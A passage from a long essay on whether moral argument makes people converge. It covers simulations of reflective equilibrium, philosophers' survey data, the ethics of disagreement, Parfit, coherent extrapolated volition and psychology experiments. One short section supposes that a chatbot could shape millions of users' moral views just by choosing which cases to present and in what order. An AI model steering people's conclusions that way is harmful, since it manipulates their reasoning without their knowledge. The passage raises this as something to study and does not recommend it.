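To keep the judgement consistently, she has to reject sentence 4. None of her three judgements implies another, so she needs all three as principles. A and F are both 1, but she now has three principles for a content of four sentences, so S falls to 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75:

Z = 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9125

She could also adopt sentence 4 and still keep her judgement about the switch, but the misfit would lower A to 0.9375. The last column of the table uses a second set of weights, which Freivogel tried in his larger simulations.

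| Clara's position | A | S | F | Z at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z at 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up the switch judgement and adopts sentence 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.9725 |
| Keeps it and uses her three judgements as principles | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.975 |
| Keeps it and adopts sentence 4 anyway | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.971 |

Clara gives up her judgement under the first set of weights, as Freivogel reports, but keeps it by a narrow margin under the second. In general, the penalty is αF/16 for reversing the judgement, αS/4 for using three principles, and αA/16 for accepting the misfit. Reversing the judgement is therefore the best option only if faithfulness weighs less than four times as much as systematicity and less than account.

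Two people could share all of Clara's judgements, accept the same arguments, and still disagree about the switch because one cares more about simple principles. They would disagree about how much a simple theory should count against a firm conviction, rather than about how bad killing is compared with letting die, as Ruth and Daniel did. No further fact about trolleys would settle their disagreement. Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to decide how much weight each consideration should get. The method itself might require certain weights, the right weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose. They concede that if each person chooses, the method's advice may seem quite arbitrary.

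### How often simulated reasoners agree

Even with fixed weights, one starting point can lead to two equilibria. Beisbart and colleagues describe a person with five initial commitments and two rival principles to choose from. Each principle implies three of the commitments and contradicts one of the others. The two resulting positions score the same, so the program picks one at random.

Freivogel measured how often such things happen, using the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. He had a computer generate 13,000 sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences with no particular meaning. For each set he generated two random starting points, as if two people were thinking about the same topic, which made 26,000 setups. He counted only full equilibria, reasoning that critics cannot fairly blame the method for results that fall short of its own standard. Only 13,621 setups led to a full equilibrium,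 so he left out nearly half.

Of those 13,621 setups, 10,440 (77%) led to just one equilibrium. In 2,444 pairs of people, each person could reach only one equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) it was the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for random starting points, but he doubts that the results would be as good for real problems, which involve far more than seven sentences and offer more chances for ties.

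The results look better for the method if agreement comes in degrees. Freivogel called two positions compatible if one person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, and average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Part of the gain in compatibility came from people making their own views consistent, since many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves and so weren't compatible with anything. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible, because each person chose a simple theory that ruled out the other's.

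Freivogel attributes most of the gain to systematicity, because few theories derive a lot from a few principles, so people who look for such theories have fewer to settle on. When he raised its weight to 0.55, 57% of the final pairs were compatible, compared with only 23% when he lowered it to 0.10. The simulated people moved closer together largely because they all preferred simple theories. A realist would need a separate argument that simple moral theories are more likely to be true.

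Some critics have charged that with this method "anything goes", so that a person could justify any view. To test this, Freivogel ran the program on 30 sets of arguments from every possible starting point. Each set had seven sentences, which allow 2,186 starting points, making 65,580 setups in total. In a typical set, 870 of the starting points led to a full equilibrium, and between them they reached only 22 different ones. The method therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but it did not rule out any single view, since in all 30 sets every sentence and its negation each appeared in at least one equilibrium. The equilibria reachable from a single starting point included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

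These results are mixed for someone arguing about a basic moral principle. The simulations identified no claim that everyone would accept after enough reflection, whatever they believed at the start. But Freivogel's starting points included every possible combination of opinions, and real people's opinions are much less varied. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later and broader test, found that the model's behaviour depends too heavily on the setup to support general conclusions about its performance.

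### Taking one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their simulated people consider cases one by one, much as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case has five features, each either present or absent. A principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, the share of features in which a case may differ from the example and still fall under the principle. For some cases, the person has an intuition that the case should be accepted or rejected. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can change the central example, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case.

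The order in which people consider cases can determine their conclusions. Suppose Clara is thinking about when people have a duty to rescue a stranger, and considers only four features of each case. Her central example is a child drowning in front of her. The child is near, nobody else can help, helping requires little sacrifice, and it is sure to work. She accepts a duty to help in any case that differs from this one in at most one of these features.

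Clara first considers a stranger trapped in a burning house. He is near and nobody else can help, but a rescue would be dangerous and might fail. She has no intuition about this case. It differs from her example in two features, so she decides there is no duty. She then considers a distant child whom a small donation would certainly save, though many other people could give the money. This case also differs in two features, but she feels she ought to help. To cover it, her principle would have to allow two differences, and it would then also cover the burning house. People in the model cannot reopen cases they have decided, so she puts the donation aside. When she returns to it, she no longer consults her intuition, and if her principle has not changed by then, she decides she has no duty to give.

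If the donation comes first, she raises her tolerance to two features and accepts a duty to give. Her new principle then implies that she also has a duty to go into the burning house. She started with the same principle and intuition in both versions, but changing the order of the cases reversed both verdicts.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran their model with groups of ten people and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. When the ten started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. They agreed more when they all started with the same principle, but less as the number of intuitions rose, because each added intuition could create a conflict that two people might handle differently. They came close to full agreement when they also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, and ranked the features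 of a case the same way. Even that did not guarantee agreement, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that real groups are very unlikely to have so much in common.

Differences between the two models explain much of the gap between their results. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a person considers the whole topic at every step and can revise any earlier judgement, so early decisions limit later ones less. The score settles conflicts, and chance matters only in a tie. People in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model see one case at a time, cannot reverse a verdict, and resolve each conflict partly by chance. They also get no reward for finding a more systematic theory, and that reward was the main source of agreement in Freivogel's simulations.

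The two studies also set different standards for success. Freivogel compared two people at a time and counted compatible or similar views as success, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter asked whether members of a group of ten reached identical principles. Freivogel's pairs often failed the stricter standard too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models because the models represent different kinds of reflection. Theirs is closer to a conversation, in which people hear about cases one after another. But people in a conversation can go back and change their minds, so the model probably exaggerates how much the order of cases matters.

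### Whether the method can correct a prejudice

Peter Singer objected in 1974 that the method gives too much weight to the judgements people start with. If someone begins with a deep prejudice, principles that fit the prejudice will seem to confirm it. Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the procedure seemed to be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He objected that people test their beliefs only against their other beliefs, and never ask whether the beliefs they began with deserved trust.

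Singer read Rawls as treating considered judgements as fixed. Rawls replied that a person holds them fixed only provisionally and may revise any of them. Clara's reversal about the switch shows that the method can overturn a firm judgement. Beisbart and colleagues answer Brandt that the method's conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness. This is correct, but it does not help anyone judge whether a particular person's weights are too conservative.

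Baumberger and Brun answer Brandt more directly. They argue that reflective equilibrium requires the resulting commitments to be coherent and enough of them to have some credibility of their own. That would exclude a coherent set of prejudices, if people can tell which commitments are credible. Ayer's objection about conflicting moral intuitions applies here too. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that we have little choice but to rely on human judgement in some form, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. If so, critics who reject all starting judgements have to explain what they would use instead.

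Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a further objection in 2010. They asked whether a good method should eventually lead rational people who follow it perfectly to agree, and argued that reflective equilibrium will not, because people with different starting points can reach different conclusions. As one remedy, they considered starting only from judgements the person is already justified in holding. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results suggest this would not be enough, since their simulated people sometimes diverged even when they shared all their intuitions and their first principle.

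Defenders of the method mostly accept that there may be several equilibria. Michael DePaul expected wide reflection to leave a small number of significantly different moral views. T. M. Scanlon distinguished between a person being justified in accepting a principle and the principle itself being justified, so two people can each be reasonable in holding principles that conflict. An anti-realist can accept this without saying more, but a realist has to add that at least one of them is wrong and that the method may not show either of them this. Scanlon and Folke Tersman suggest that learning about the disagreement should itself prompt both people to think again, but neither simulation lets people learn what others have concluded.

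In his later work, Rawls hoped for a more limited kind of agreement, in which citizens with incompatible moral doctrines could all accept the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. Lohse tested a simplified version of this idea in 70,000 simulated processes, each with four doctrines and one political conception of justice. People came to accept the political conception in 33.5% of the runs on average when none of the doctrines implied it, and in 74.5% when all four did. When all four were neutral about it, nobody accepted it, partly because Lohse gave his simulated citizens no initial opinions about politics. If Rawls was right, Jane and Eric might both support a law against the cruellest farming methods without settling how much a chicken's pain matters. Each would need a reason that follows from what they already believe, so someone trying to persuade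 them both might have to give them different arguments.

### Whoever chooses the cases

In the example about rescuing strangers, Clara's conclusion depended on which case she considered first. If a friend or a chatbot had presented the cases, the order they chose would have influenced her conclusion, even if they said nothing false and made no bad arguments. The example shows that order can matter even to someone who reasons without mistakes, but we need experiments to find out how strongly it affects real people.

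The choice of principles gives an interlocutor a similar influence. Return to the trolley cases, and suppose Clara's weights are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, another of the settings Freivogel tried. With only the four sentences to consider, her best position is to give up her judgement about the switch, which scores 0.984. The best she can do while keeping it is 0.966. Now someone proposes a fifth sentence: it is wrong to kill a person if that person's death is the means of saving others. This explains her verdicts about the judge and the bridge, and it does not condemn the bystander at the switch, because the workman's death does not help to save the five. Clara can now keep all her judgements with two principles, sentence 2 and the new one. They have a content of five sentences, so S is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. If she gives up the switch judgement instead, F is 0.96:

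Keeping it: Z = 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.96 + 0.25 = 0.992

Giving it up: Z = 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.990

The best position is now to keep the judgement. An interlocutor who wanted her to give it up could have left out the fifth sentence.

Clara can partly protect herself by going back to the first case after hearing the last, asking what someone on the other side would have raised, and checking whether taking the cases and principles in a different order would change her view. If it would, the reasons she has heard do not yet settle the matter. None of this fully removes the other party's influence, because she cannot reconsider a case or principle that nobody has mentioned.

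Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when people reach the same equilibrium, it is probably partly because they influence one another. Judges follow precedent, for example, and philosophy teachers tell students which analysis of a thought experiment most people accept. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, people ended up closer together when they started from the same principle and saw the cases in the same order. A chatbot that took millions of users through the same cases in the same order could likewise bring their moral views closer together. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the shared view was right, since a different selection of cases might have led them to agree on something else.

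## What philosophers' long record of disagreement shows

Moral philosophers have argued about basic principles for more than two thousand years, and most of those working today know the main arguments on every side. If argument tends to bring people to the same basic principles, it should have done so among them. The best evidence of what philosophers now believe is the PhilPapers Surveys of academic philosophers, conducted in 2009 and 2020. In 2020, the organizers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

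One question was about the three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Deontologists hold that outcomes aren't all that matters, so a promise can bind someone even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 37.0% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism. They agreed more about moral realism, with 62.1% accepting or leaning toward it and 26.1% toward anti-realism. If the realists are right, a large share of the profession is wrong about which theory is true.

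On Jane and Eric's question, 48.0% of respondents thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, while 44.9% thought it wrong. Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do, know this debate best, but they were about as divided as the other respondents, with 48.7% thinking it wrong.

### What changed in eleven years

The organizers also compared the answers of people who took part both times, because a single survey cannot show whether argument is slowly bringing people closer to agreement. Their main measure of change, which they called swing, was under 2 percentage points for most answers but 4 points or more for consequentialism and virtue ethics.

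| Same people | 2009 | 2020 | Change | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| Other answers | 31.8% | 36.8% | +5.0 | |

The swing in the last column is the change in an answer's relative strength, which PhilPeople, the online directory that publishes the comparison, defines as the answer's share minus the average share of all the listed answers. In 2009 the three theories averaged 22.73%, and virtue ethics was 6.73 points below average. In 2020 they averaged 21.07%, and virtue ethics was 2.37 points below. Its swing was therefore about 4.4 points, although its share rose by only 2.7. The average fell because more people gave other answers in 2020, partly because the new questionnaire made it easier to endorse several theories at once.

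Swings are also net figures. If ten consequentialists become deontologists and ten deontologists become consequentialists, twenty people have changed their minds and every number in the table stays the same. At least 7.7% of these philosophers must have given a different answer in 2020, because deontology and consequentialism together lost that share. But the totals could be the same even if every philosopher in the group had switched. The organizers thought the small swings tended to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views, but the swings would also fit a profession in which people often change their minds in opposite directions.

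Data on how each philosopher's answers changed would settle the matter, but the published comparison gives only totals. De Cruz's *Religious disagreement* came closer to individual data by taking account of recent changes in philosophers' religious outlook, though not in their ethics.

Besides measuring stubbornness, such a count could help show whether one side has missed something. Woodard (2025) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* that someone who has changed sides often provides better evidence against their old view than someone who has always rejected it. Suppose Bella puts friendship before family. If Alicia has always put family first, Bella can suppose that Alicia never appreciated the importance of friendship. If Alicia used to agree with Bella, Bella can't explain the disagreement that way, and she has some reason to think Alicia noticed something she has missed.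 The same applies to groups. If many consequentialists became virtue ethicists and almost none went the other way, people on both sides would want to know why.

Woodard warns that the explanation might be fashion or career pressure. She recalls that the ancient sceptic Arcesilaus, when asked why pupils of other schools joined the Epicureans but no Epicurean ever left, answered that a man can become a eunuch but not the reverse.

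A profession's overall views can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older members retire and younger ones replace them. In 2020, younger philosophers were more likely to favour veganism, and no other answer to the main questions was as strongly linked to respondents' year of birth. If that difference lasts, philosophers will increasingly side with Jane even if no one like Eric is ever persuaded. But the question was new in 2020, so nobody can yet rule out that philosophers become less supportive of veganism as they age.

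### Agreement about cases

Mark Boespflug suspected that philosophers' reputation for disagreement was exaggerated, and he tested this with two surveys, published in *Episteme*. He recruited participants for the first through two popular philosophy blogs and counted the answers of 364 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom worked on ethics. Since people who answer such an advertisement may be unusual, he then invited 136 ethicists at randomly selected American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

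Both groups divided fairly evenly on moral theory, as in the PhilPapers results. But a clear majority agreed on most of the roughly 100 issues he asked about. Excluding the undecided, 91% of the first group wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Among those who worked on punishment, 85% wanted capital punishment to be illegal. In the second group, 98% held that governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and every participant condemned slavery and the killing of people for their religious beliefs. Opinion was balanced on a minority of issues, including abortion in the last three months, zoos, cuts to police funding, and preferences in hiring by race or gender.

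How much agreement a survey finds depends partly on the wording of its questions. Boespflug found that most ethicists condemned eating factory-farmed meat, but the balance changed sharply when he asked about humanely raised meat. The PhilPapers question specified only "ordinary circumstances", and the answers split almost evenly. Some of the philosophers who sided with Eric on that question may have been picturing a different kind of farm from those who sided with Jane.

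### Whether shared politics explains the agreement

Boespflug's participants were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative. Perhaps they agree about guns and abortion because they share a political outlook, and came up with their arguments later. In that case, their agreement would be weak evidence that argument leads people to the same verdicts. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrates the problem with a group of advisers who always think alike, so that someone who has heard one of them learns nothing from hearing the rest.

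Boespflug replies that ethicists who hold rival theories reach the same verdicts through different reasoning, which suggests considerable independent thought. He adds that a profession prone to groupthink would surely agree about moral theory too. But political parties take no position on deontology, so people who got their moral views from their politics would probably agree on gun laws and still disagree about theory, much as these ethicists do. The even splits on police funding and hiring preferences are better evidence for his view, because those questions divide left from right and a shared ideology should have produced agreement.

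His main reply is that the conservatives in his samples did not consistently take conservative positions. In the first survey, 47% of them wanted capital punishment to be illegal and 55% wanted stricter gun laws. But politics can make a difference even when conservatives split evenly, because everyone else may answer differently. Far more than 47% of the whole group opposed capital punishment. The contrast is stark on abortion, where only 10% of the conservatives called themselves pro-choice.

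The surveys also included very few conservatives. With ten liberals for each conservative, the first survey had at most about 33 conservatives and the second about four. Nearly all the percentages reported for conservatives in the second survey are multiples of 25, as expected with four people. None of them called themselves pro-choice, yet 75%, or roughly three people, wanted first-trimester abortion to be legal. These samples are too small to rule out the political explanation.

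Religion may matter as much as politics. In the PhilPapers survey, 66.9% of respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism, and belief in God was among the strongest predictors of thinking abortion is wrong. If more philosophers believed in God, they might well agree less about abortion, even if they argued just as carefully.

### Shared verdicts without shared principles

If at least some of the agreement about cases is real, it resembles what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called incompletely theorized agreements in the 1990s. Three people can agree that the law should protect an endangered species even if one cares about nature for its own sake, another hopes the species will yield a medicine, and the third fears for the ecosystem. Sunstein thought that judges are often right to settle a case this way without settling the deeper theory, because they have to reach decisions together and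 will never agree about foundations.

Rawls hoped for political agreement on more general principles, such as freedom of religion, which he called an overlapping consensus. He distinguished it from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other because neither could win, and either would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep the shared principles even if it came to dominate, because it accepts them as right. Boespflug asked his ethicists mainly about particular practices and laws, so they fit Sunstein's description better.

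Agreement of this kind is enough to pass a law or run a hospital ethics committee. It helps much less with a new case, where people have to fall back on principles they do not share. Philosophers designed the trolley problem to bring out cases where those principles give different answers. In 2020, 56.0% of respondents said one should not push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and 22.0% said one should. Consequentialists were noticeably more willing to push. The theories differ less clearly on most everyday questions, which may be one reason ethicists can agree about so many of them.

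Agreement about what to do also cannot show which principle is right. In *Are We Climbing the Same Mountain?*, Crisp (2020) describes two people who keep their promises. One follows the rule "keep your promises, because keeping promises is right". The other tries to avoid any act whose consequences include a broken promise. They always do the same thing, but they disagree about why. Similarly, if Jane and Eric came to agree about every farm in the country, they might still value different things for their own sake.

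### What disagreement should do to a person's confidence

Someone who learns how divided philosophers are may wonder whether to keep their own beliefs. Conciliationism is the view that learning that equally well-placed people disagree with you should lower your confidence. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) illustrates it with a restaurant bill. If you work out in your head that everyone owes $35, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $40, you should stop believing your figure until one of you has checked. But if nineteen of twenty equally able friends also got $35, you could reasonably conclude that the other one had made a mistake.

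The numbers on each side therefore matter. Cosker-Rowland counts a division of opinion as substantial if it is no more lopsided than about 60/40 or, where people are choosing among several theories, if no theory has a clear majority. When a person's equals are that divided and about equally confident, that person should suspend belief. The table applies this standard to the 2020 results, leaving out respondents who took neither side.

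| Question | Split | Substantial division? |
|---|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right | No majority | Yes |
| Eating animals is permissible / wrong | 52 / 48 | Yes |
| Moral realism / anti-realism | 70 / 30 | No |
| Do not push the man / push him | 72 / 28 | No |
| First-trimester abortion is permissible / wrong | 86 / 14 | No |

By this standard, Jane and Eric should both suspend judgment about eating meat if they regard these philosophers as their equals on the question. People who side with the majority on any of the last three questions may keep that belief, perhaps with less confidence.

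Much depends on whether people who disagree have reason to regard each other as equally likely to be right. Elga argues that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate often don't, because they disagree about so much else, such as whether humans have souls. Katia Vavova similarly argues that when a dispute comes down to basic principles, neither person has any positive reason to trust the other's judgement. Cosker-Rowland replies that many moral disputes take place between people who agree about nearly everything else and respect each other's judgement. If Jane trusts Eric completely on honesty, justice and the care of children, for example, she has some reason to trust him about chickens too, even if their disagreement there is basic.

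Kieran Setiya objects that conciliationism would make us defer to monsters. He imagines a community whose members are as intelligent as we are and share all our factual beliefs, but think it right to kill innocent people brutally for the pleasure of the majority. Cosker-Rowland answers that these people's accurate factual beliefs give us no reason to think they are reliable about morality, just as someone's skill at arithmetic gives us no reason to trust them about physics. The answer is plausible, but it lets people use their own moral views to decide whose moral views count. Eric could dismiss Jane as unreliable in the same way if he found her position on animals outrageous enough.

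Conciliationism also casts doubt on itself, because philosophers disagree about whether it is true. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, concludes that its supporters cannot rationally use it to argue for moral doubt. David Christensen, who defends the view, concedes that he and others drawn to it should not be confident that it is correct. Elga applies the principle to every dispute except the one about itself, but Sampson replies that philosophers dispute the reasons for that exception too. The problem is a strong objection to demanding that moral philosophers suspend judgement on every disputed question. It does not affect the restaurant example, however, and a person can take disagreement as a reason for some caution without accepting any general theory of it.

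If both sides suspend belief, one may still have to change what it does. Cosker-Rowland considers the principle that people may do something only if they are justified in believing it permissible. For example, a police officer at a shooting range should not fire if, for all she knows, a cleaner is behind the targets. Anyone who accepts this principle and suspends belief about whether eating meat is permissible has to stop eating it. That would be a large practical victory for Jane, though she would have to stop claiming to know that Eric was wrong. The principle gives no guidance when every option has serious critics. A doctor may doubt both that it is right to help a patient die and that it is right to refuse, but still has to do one or the other.

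Crisp draws the gentler lesson that philosophers should suspend judgement about their basic ethical views but keep reporting how things seem to them and looking for faults in their own positions. He compares them to equally experienced cavers, lost in the dark, who each favour a different way out. The cavers are more likely to escape if they examine one another's plans than if each tries to win the argument.

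### Whether the theories could meet

Derek Parfit was more hopeful. He suggested that some rival theorists are climbing the same mountain from different sides, and in 2011 he tried to show where their theories converge. His argument, as Crisp sets it out, combines three views. A Kantian of the kind Parfit defends follows the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. T. M. Scanlon's contractualist follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. A rule consequentialist follows the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

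Parfit argued that the principles that would make things go best are the only ones everyone could rationally choose. If so, Kantians have to follow the same principles as rule consequentialists. It would also follow that no one could reasonably reject these principles, so contractualists have to follow them too. Parfit called the result the Triple Theory.

Crisp doubts that many people would come to accept Parfit's theory. Most consequentialists judge each act by its own results and have never been much attracted to rule consequentialism. Crisp also thinks that people's reasons to act depend much more directly on the well-being their acts produce. The theory leaves out egoists, who believe that each person should pursue their own good. It also leaves virtue ethics out of the three views it combines, although virtue ethics was the most popular answer in the 2020 survey. Crisp thinks virtue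 ethicists should call themselves deontologists, which might reduce this problem. He thinks different theories could sometimes recommend the same acts, but if they agreed about what makes those acts right, they would no longer be different theories.

A philosopher could accept Parfit's conclusion but explain it differently, so the Triple Theory might produce another case in which philosophers agree on a verdict but not on the principles behind it. The theory is mainly useful to someone arguing about basic values because it shows that theories with very different starting points may overlap more than their supporters think.

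### Forecasts of agreement after much longer reflection

Perhaps philosophers still disagree only because they have not had enough time or intelligence. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal, coherent extrapolated volition, for a future AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Its developers would not program in a moral theory. Yudkowsky did not assume that the wishes would agree about everything, and where they conflicted, the AI was supposed to hold back. The plan therefore needs enough agreement to give the AI something useful to do. It also needs a method for extrapolating each person's wishes, and the simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest that the choice of method would affect the result.

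In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against expecting most people to converge on the right moral view and act on it. They accept that people with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement is weak evidence of shared terminal values. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. But given enough technology, the first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor result.

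The essay compares the moral reflection people have done so far to a short walk. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close. After a hundred miles, even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. The comparison assumes that reflection does not lead people toward the same place. A realist could reply that it does, just as explorers with different maps can correct their maps against the same coastline.

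Forethought therefore considers what would follow if realism were true, and is still pessimistic. The correct view might strike most people as strange and demanding. If believing it automatically motivated people to act on it, they might avoid learning about it, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they might accept the view without changing what they do. Many people would also refuse to follow the argument wherever it led. For example, someone choosing a birthday present for a partner may suspect that, after very long reflection, the partner's happiness would seem no more important than a stranger's, and still buy the present.

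If anti-realism is true, no independent fact leads people to the same view, and they have many choices to make, including which experiences are best, how to weigh one good against another, and how much to trust a first intuition against a simple theory. Better reasoning can remove contradictions and factual errors without settling these questions. According to the essay, advanced AI could let each person explore far more arguments than anyone can today, but people who begin with different intuitions and trust different methods could still reach different conclusions.

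The standard for agreement in this argument is very high. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value, so even two committed utilitarians would fail their test if they disagreed about which kinds of mind are happiest. Jane and Eric could also fail it and still come to agree, for good reasons, about how much a chicken's pain matters.

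Forethought puts more hope in bargaining, which lets people cooperate without having to persuade each other. If one person cares most about recycling and another about litter, the first can agree to litter less if the second recycles more, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, groups with different ideals might divide up distant galaxies and each come close to what they want. Considerations like these helped move MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

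## Experiments on moral argument between people

Surveys of philosophers record their views after decades of argument, but not the effect of any particular argument. Psychologists can measure that effect by giving an argument to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Most measured case judgements, such as Eric's verdict on a chicken dinner, which can change while all his values stay the same. An argument can also lead someone to apply an existing value to something new. If Eric hates cruelty and comes to see chicken farming as cruel, he has changed his mind about farming but cares about cruelty as much as before. Few researchers have tried to change how much people care about something for its own sake. None of this work involved AI, though other researchers have since run similar tests with chatbots.

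### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about a story designed to leave no room for harm. Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students thought the siblings' behaviour was OK. An interviewer then played devil's advocate, reminding students who mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage that the story ruled these out. By the end, 32% thought the behaviour was OK. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as support for Hume's view that moral verdicts come from feelings.

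Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had not believed the story. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was about 25 out of 100. They then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict, though most withdrew reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen students said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But all 21 expected the siblings or people close to them to suffer. When the interviewers pointed out this conflict to 17 of them, all admitted that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressure to withdraw them, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

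In a third study, Royzman and his colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object to what the siblings did. Of 53 students, only 14 accepted both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 had still answered that the act was not OK. In interviews, two women resolved this contradiction in opposite ways, one by changing her verdict and the other by giving up the principle about harm. A third student explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, and the fourth kept all his answers but could not reconcile them. Two people are too few to show how often this happens, but one of them revised a general principle because an interviewer showed her that it conflicted with her other views.

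In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected that Royzman's test excluded too many people. Someone may agree with a reason when a questionnaire offers it, even if their verdict never depended on that reason. In their first study, 22 people ended up seeing nothing wrong with what the siblings did, but 12 of them endorsed one of the principles that supposedly led others to condemn it. McHugh and his colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both endorsed the principle and expressed it in their own words.

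| Who remains in the analysis | Admitted having no reason, first study | Admitted having no reason, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 |
| Only people who endorsed neither principle | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 |
| Everyone except people who both endorsed and expressed a principle | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 |

So some dumbfounding probably does occur, but even by the highest count, about four in five people did not admit to it. The second study also asked about boxing and contact sports, to test whether people applied the idea of harm consistently. Only one participant applied it consistently throughout. This is a harsh test, because someone can worry about damage to a family without objecting to injuries in sport, and McHugh and colleagues accept that people may have narrower principles about harm.

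Whichever count is right, few people in these experiments changed their judgement of a case, and there was no sign that anyone changed a terminal value. In McHugh's two studies, 8 of 110 people and 15 of 111 changed their answer after reading counterarguments, mostly to or from a neutral position. The interviews also suggest that a person who has stopped replying may still reject one of the factual assumptions, so an arguer who wins the exchange has not necessarily found out what the person's judgement is based on.

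### Reasons before and after a decision

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) used less peculiar stories. People chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and could then choose again. Those who read only opposing reasons switched slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones, but most people in every group kept their original choice. People's first choice predicted their final choice far better than the reasons they had read did. They also rated reasons for their own choice as better than reasons for the other option.

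Sticking to a decision isn't always a failure, though that bias seems discouraging for anyone who hopes to argue productively. Dilemmas are hard because both options have good reasons behind them, and a person who has already weighed an opposing reason doesn't need to change their mind on reading it again. The experiment measured judgements about cases, so it doesn't show whether any of the reasons affected how much people cared about the things at stake.

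Reasons may have more influence on people who have not yet made a choice. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people were asked to think about reasons and others to rely on their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. Here too, only judgements about particular cases changed. The participants presumably already thought harm was bad, so reflection probably led them to pay more attention to a value they already held.

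People also change their moral judgements when nobody has argued with them. Rehren (2020) compared how stable several kinds of moral judgement are over time and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake this drift for the effect of an argument.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, the order in which people considered cases could determine their conclusions. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found a similar effect among professional philosophers, whose verdicts were affected by order about as much as those of two comparison groups. The cases concerned the trolley problem, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck (whether someone deserves more blame when an act happens to turn out badly). In the trolley problem, people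 tend to judge a bystander who diverts the trolley with a switch more harshly if they first consider pushing a man off a footbridge.

The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles related to the cases. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Their answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases, so their stated principles changed without anyone giving them an argument. They may have been fitting their principles to the judgements they had just made, as Rawls recommended. But a philosopher who would have accepted the doctrine if the same cases had come in a different order has not found a good reason to reject it.

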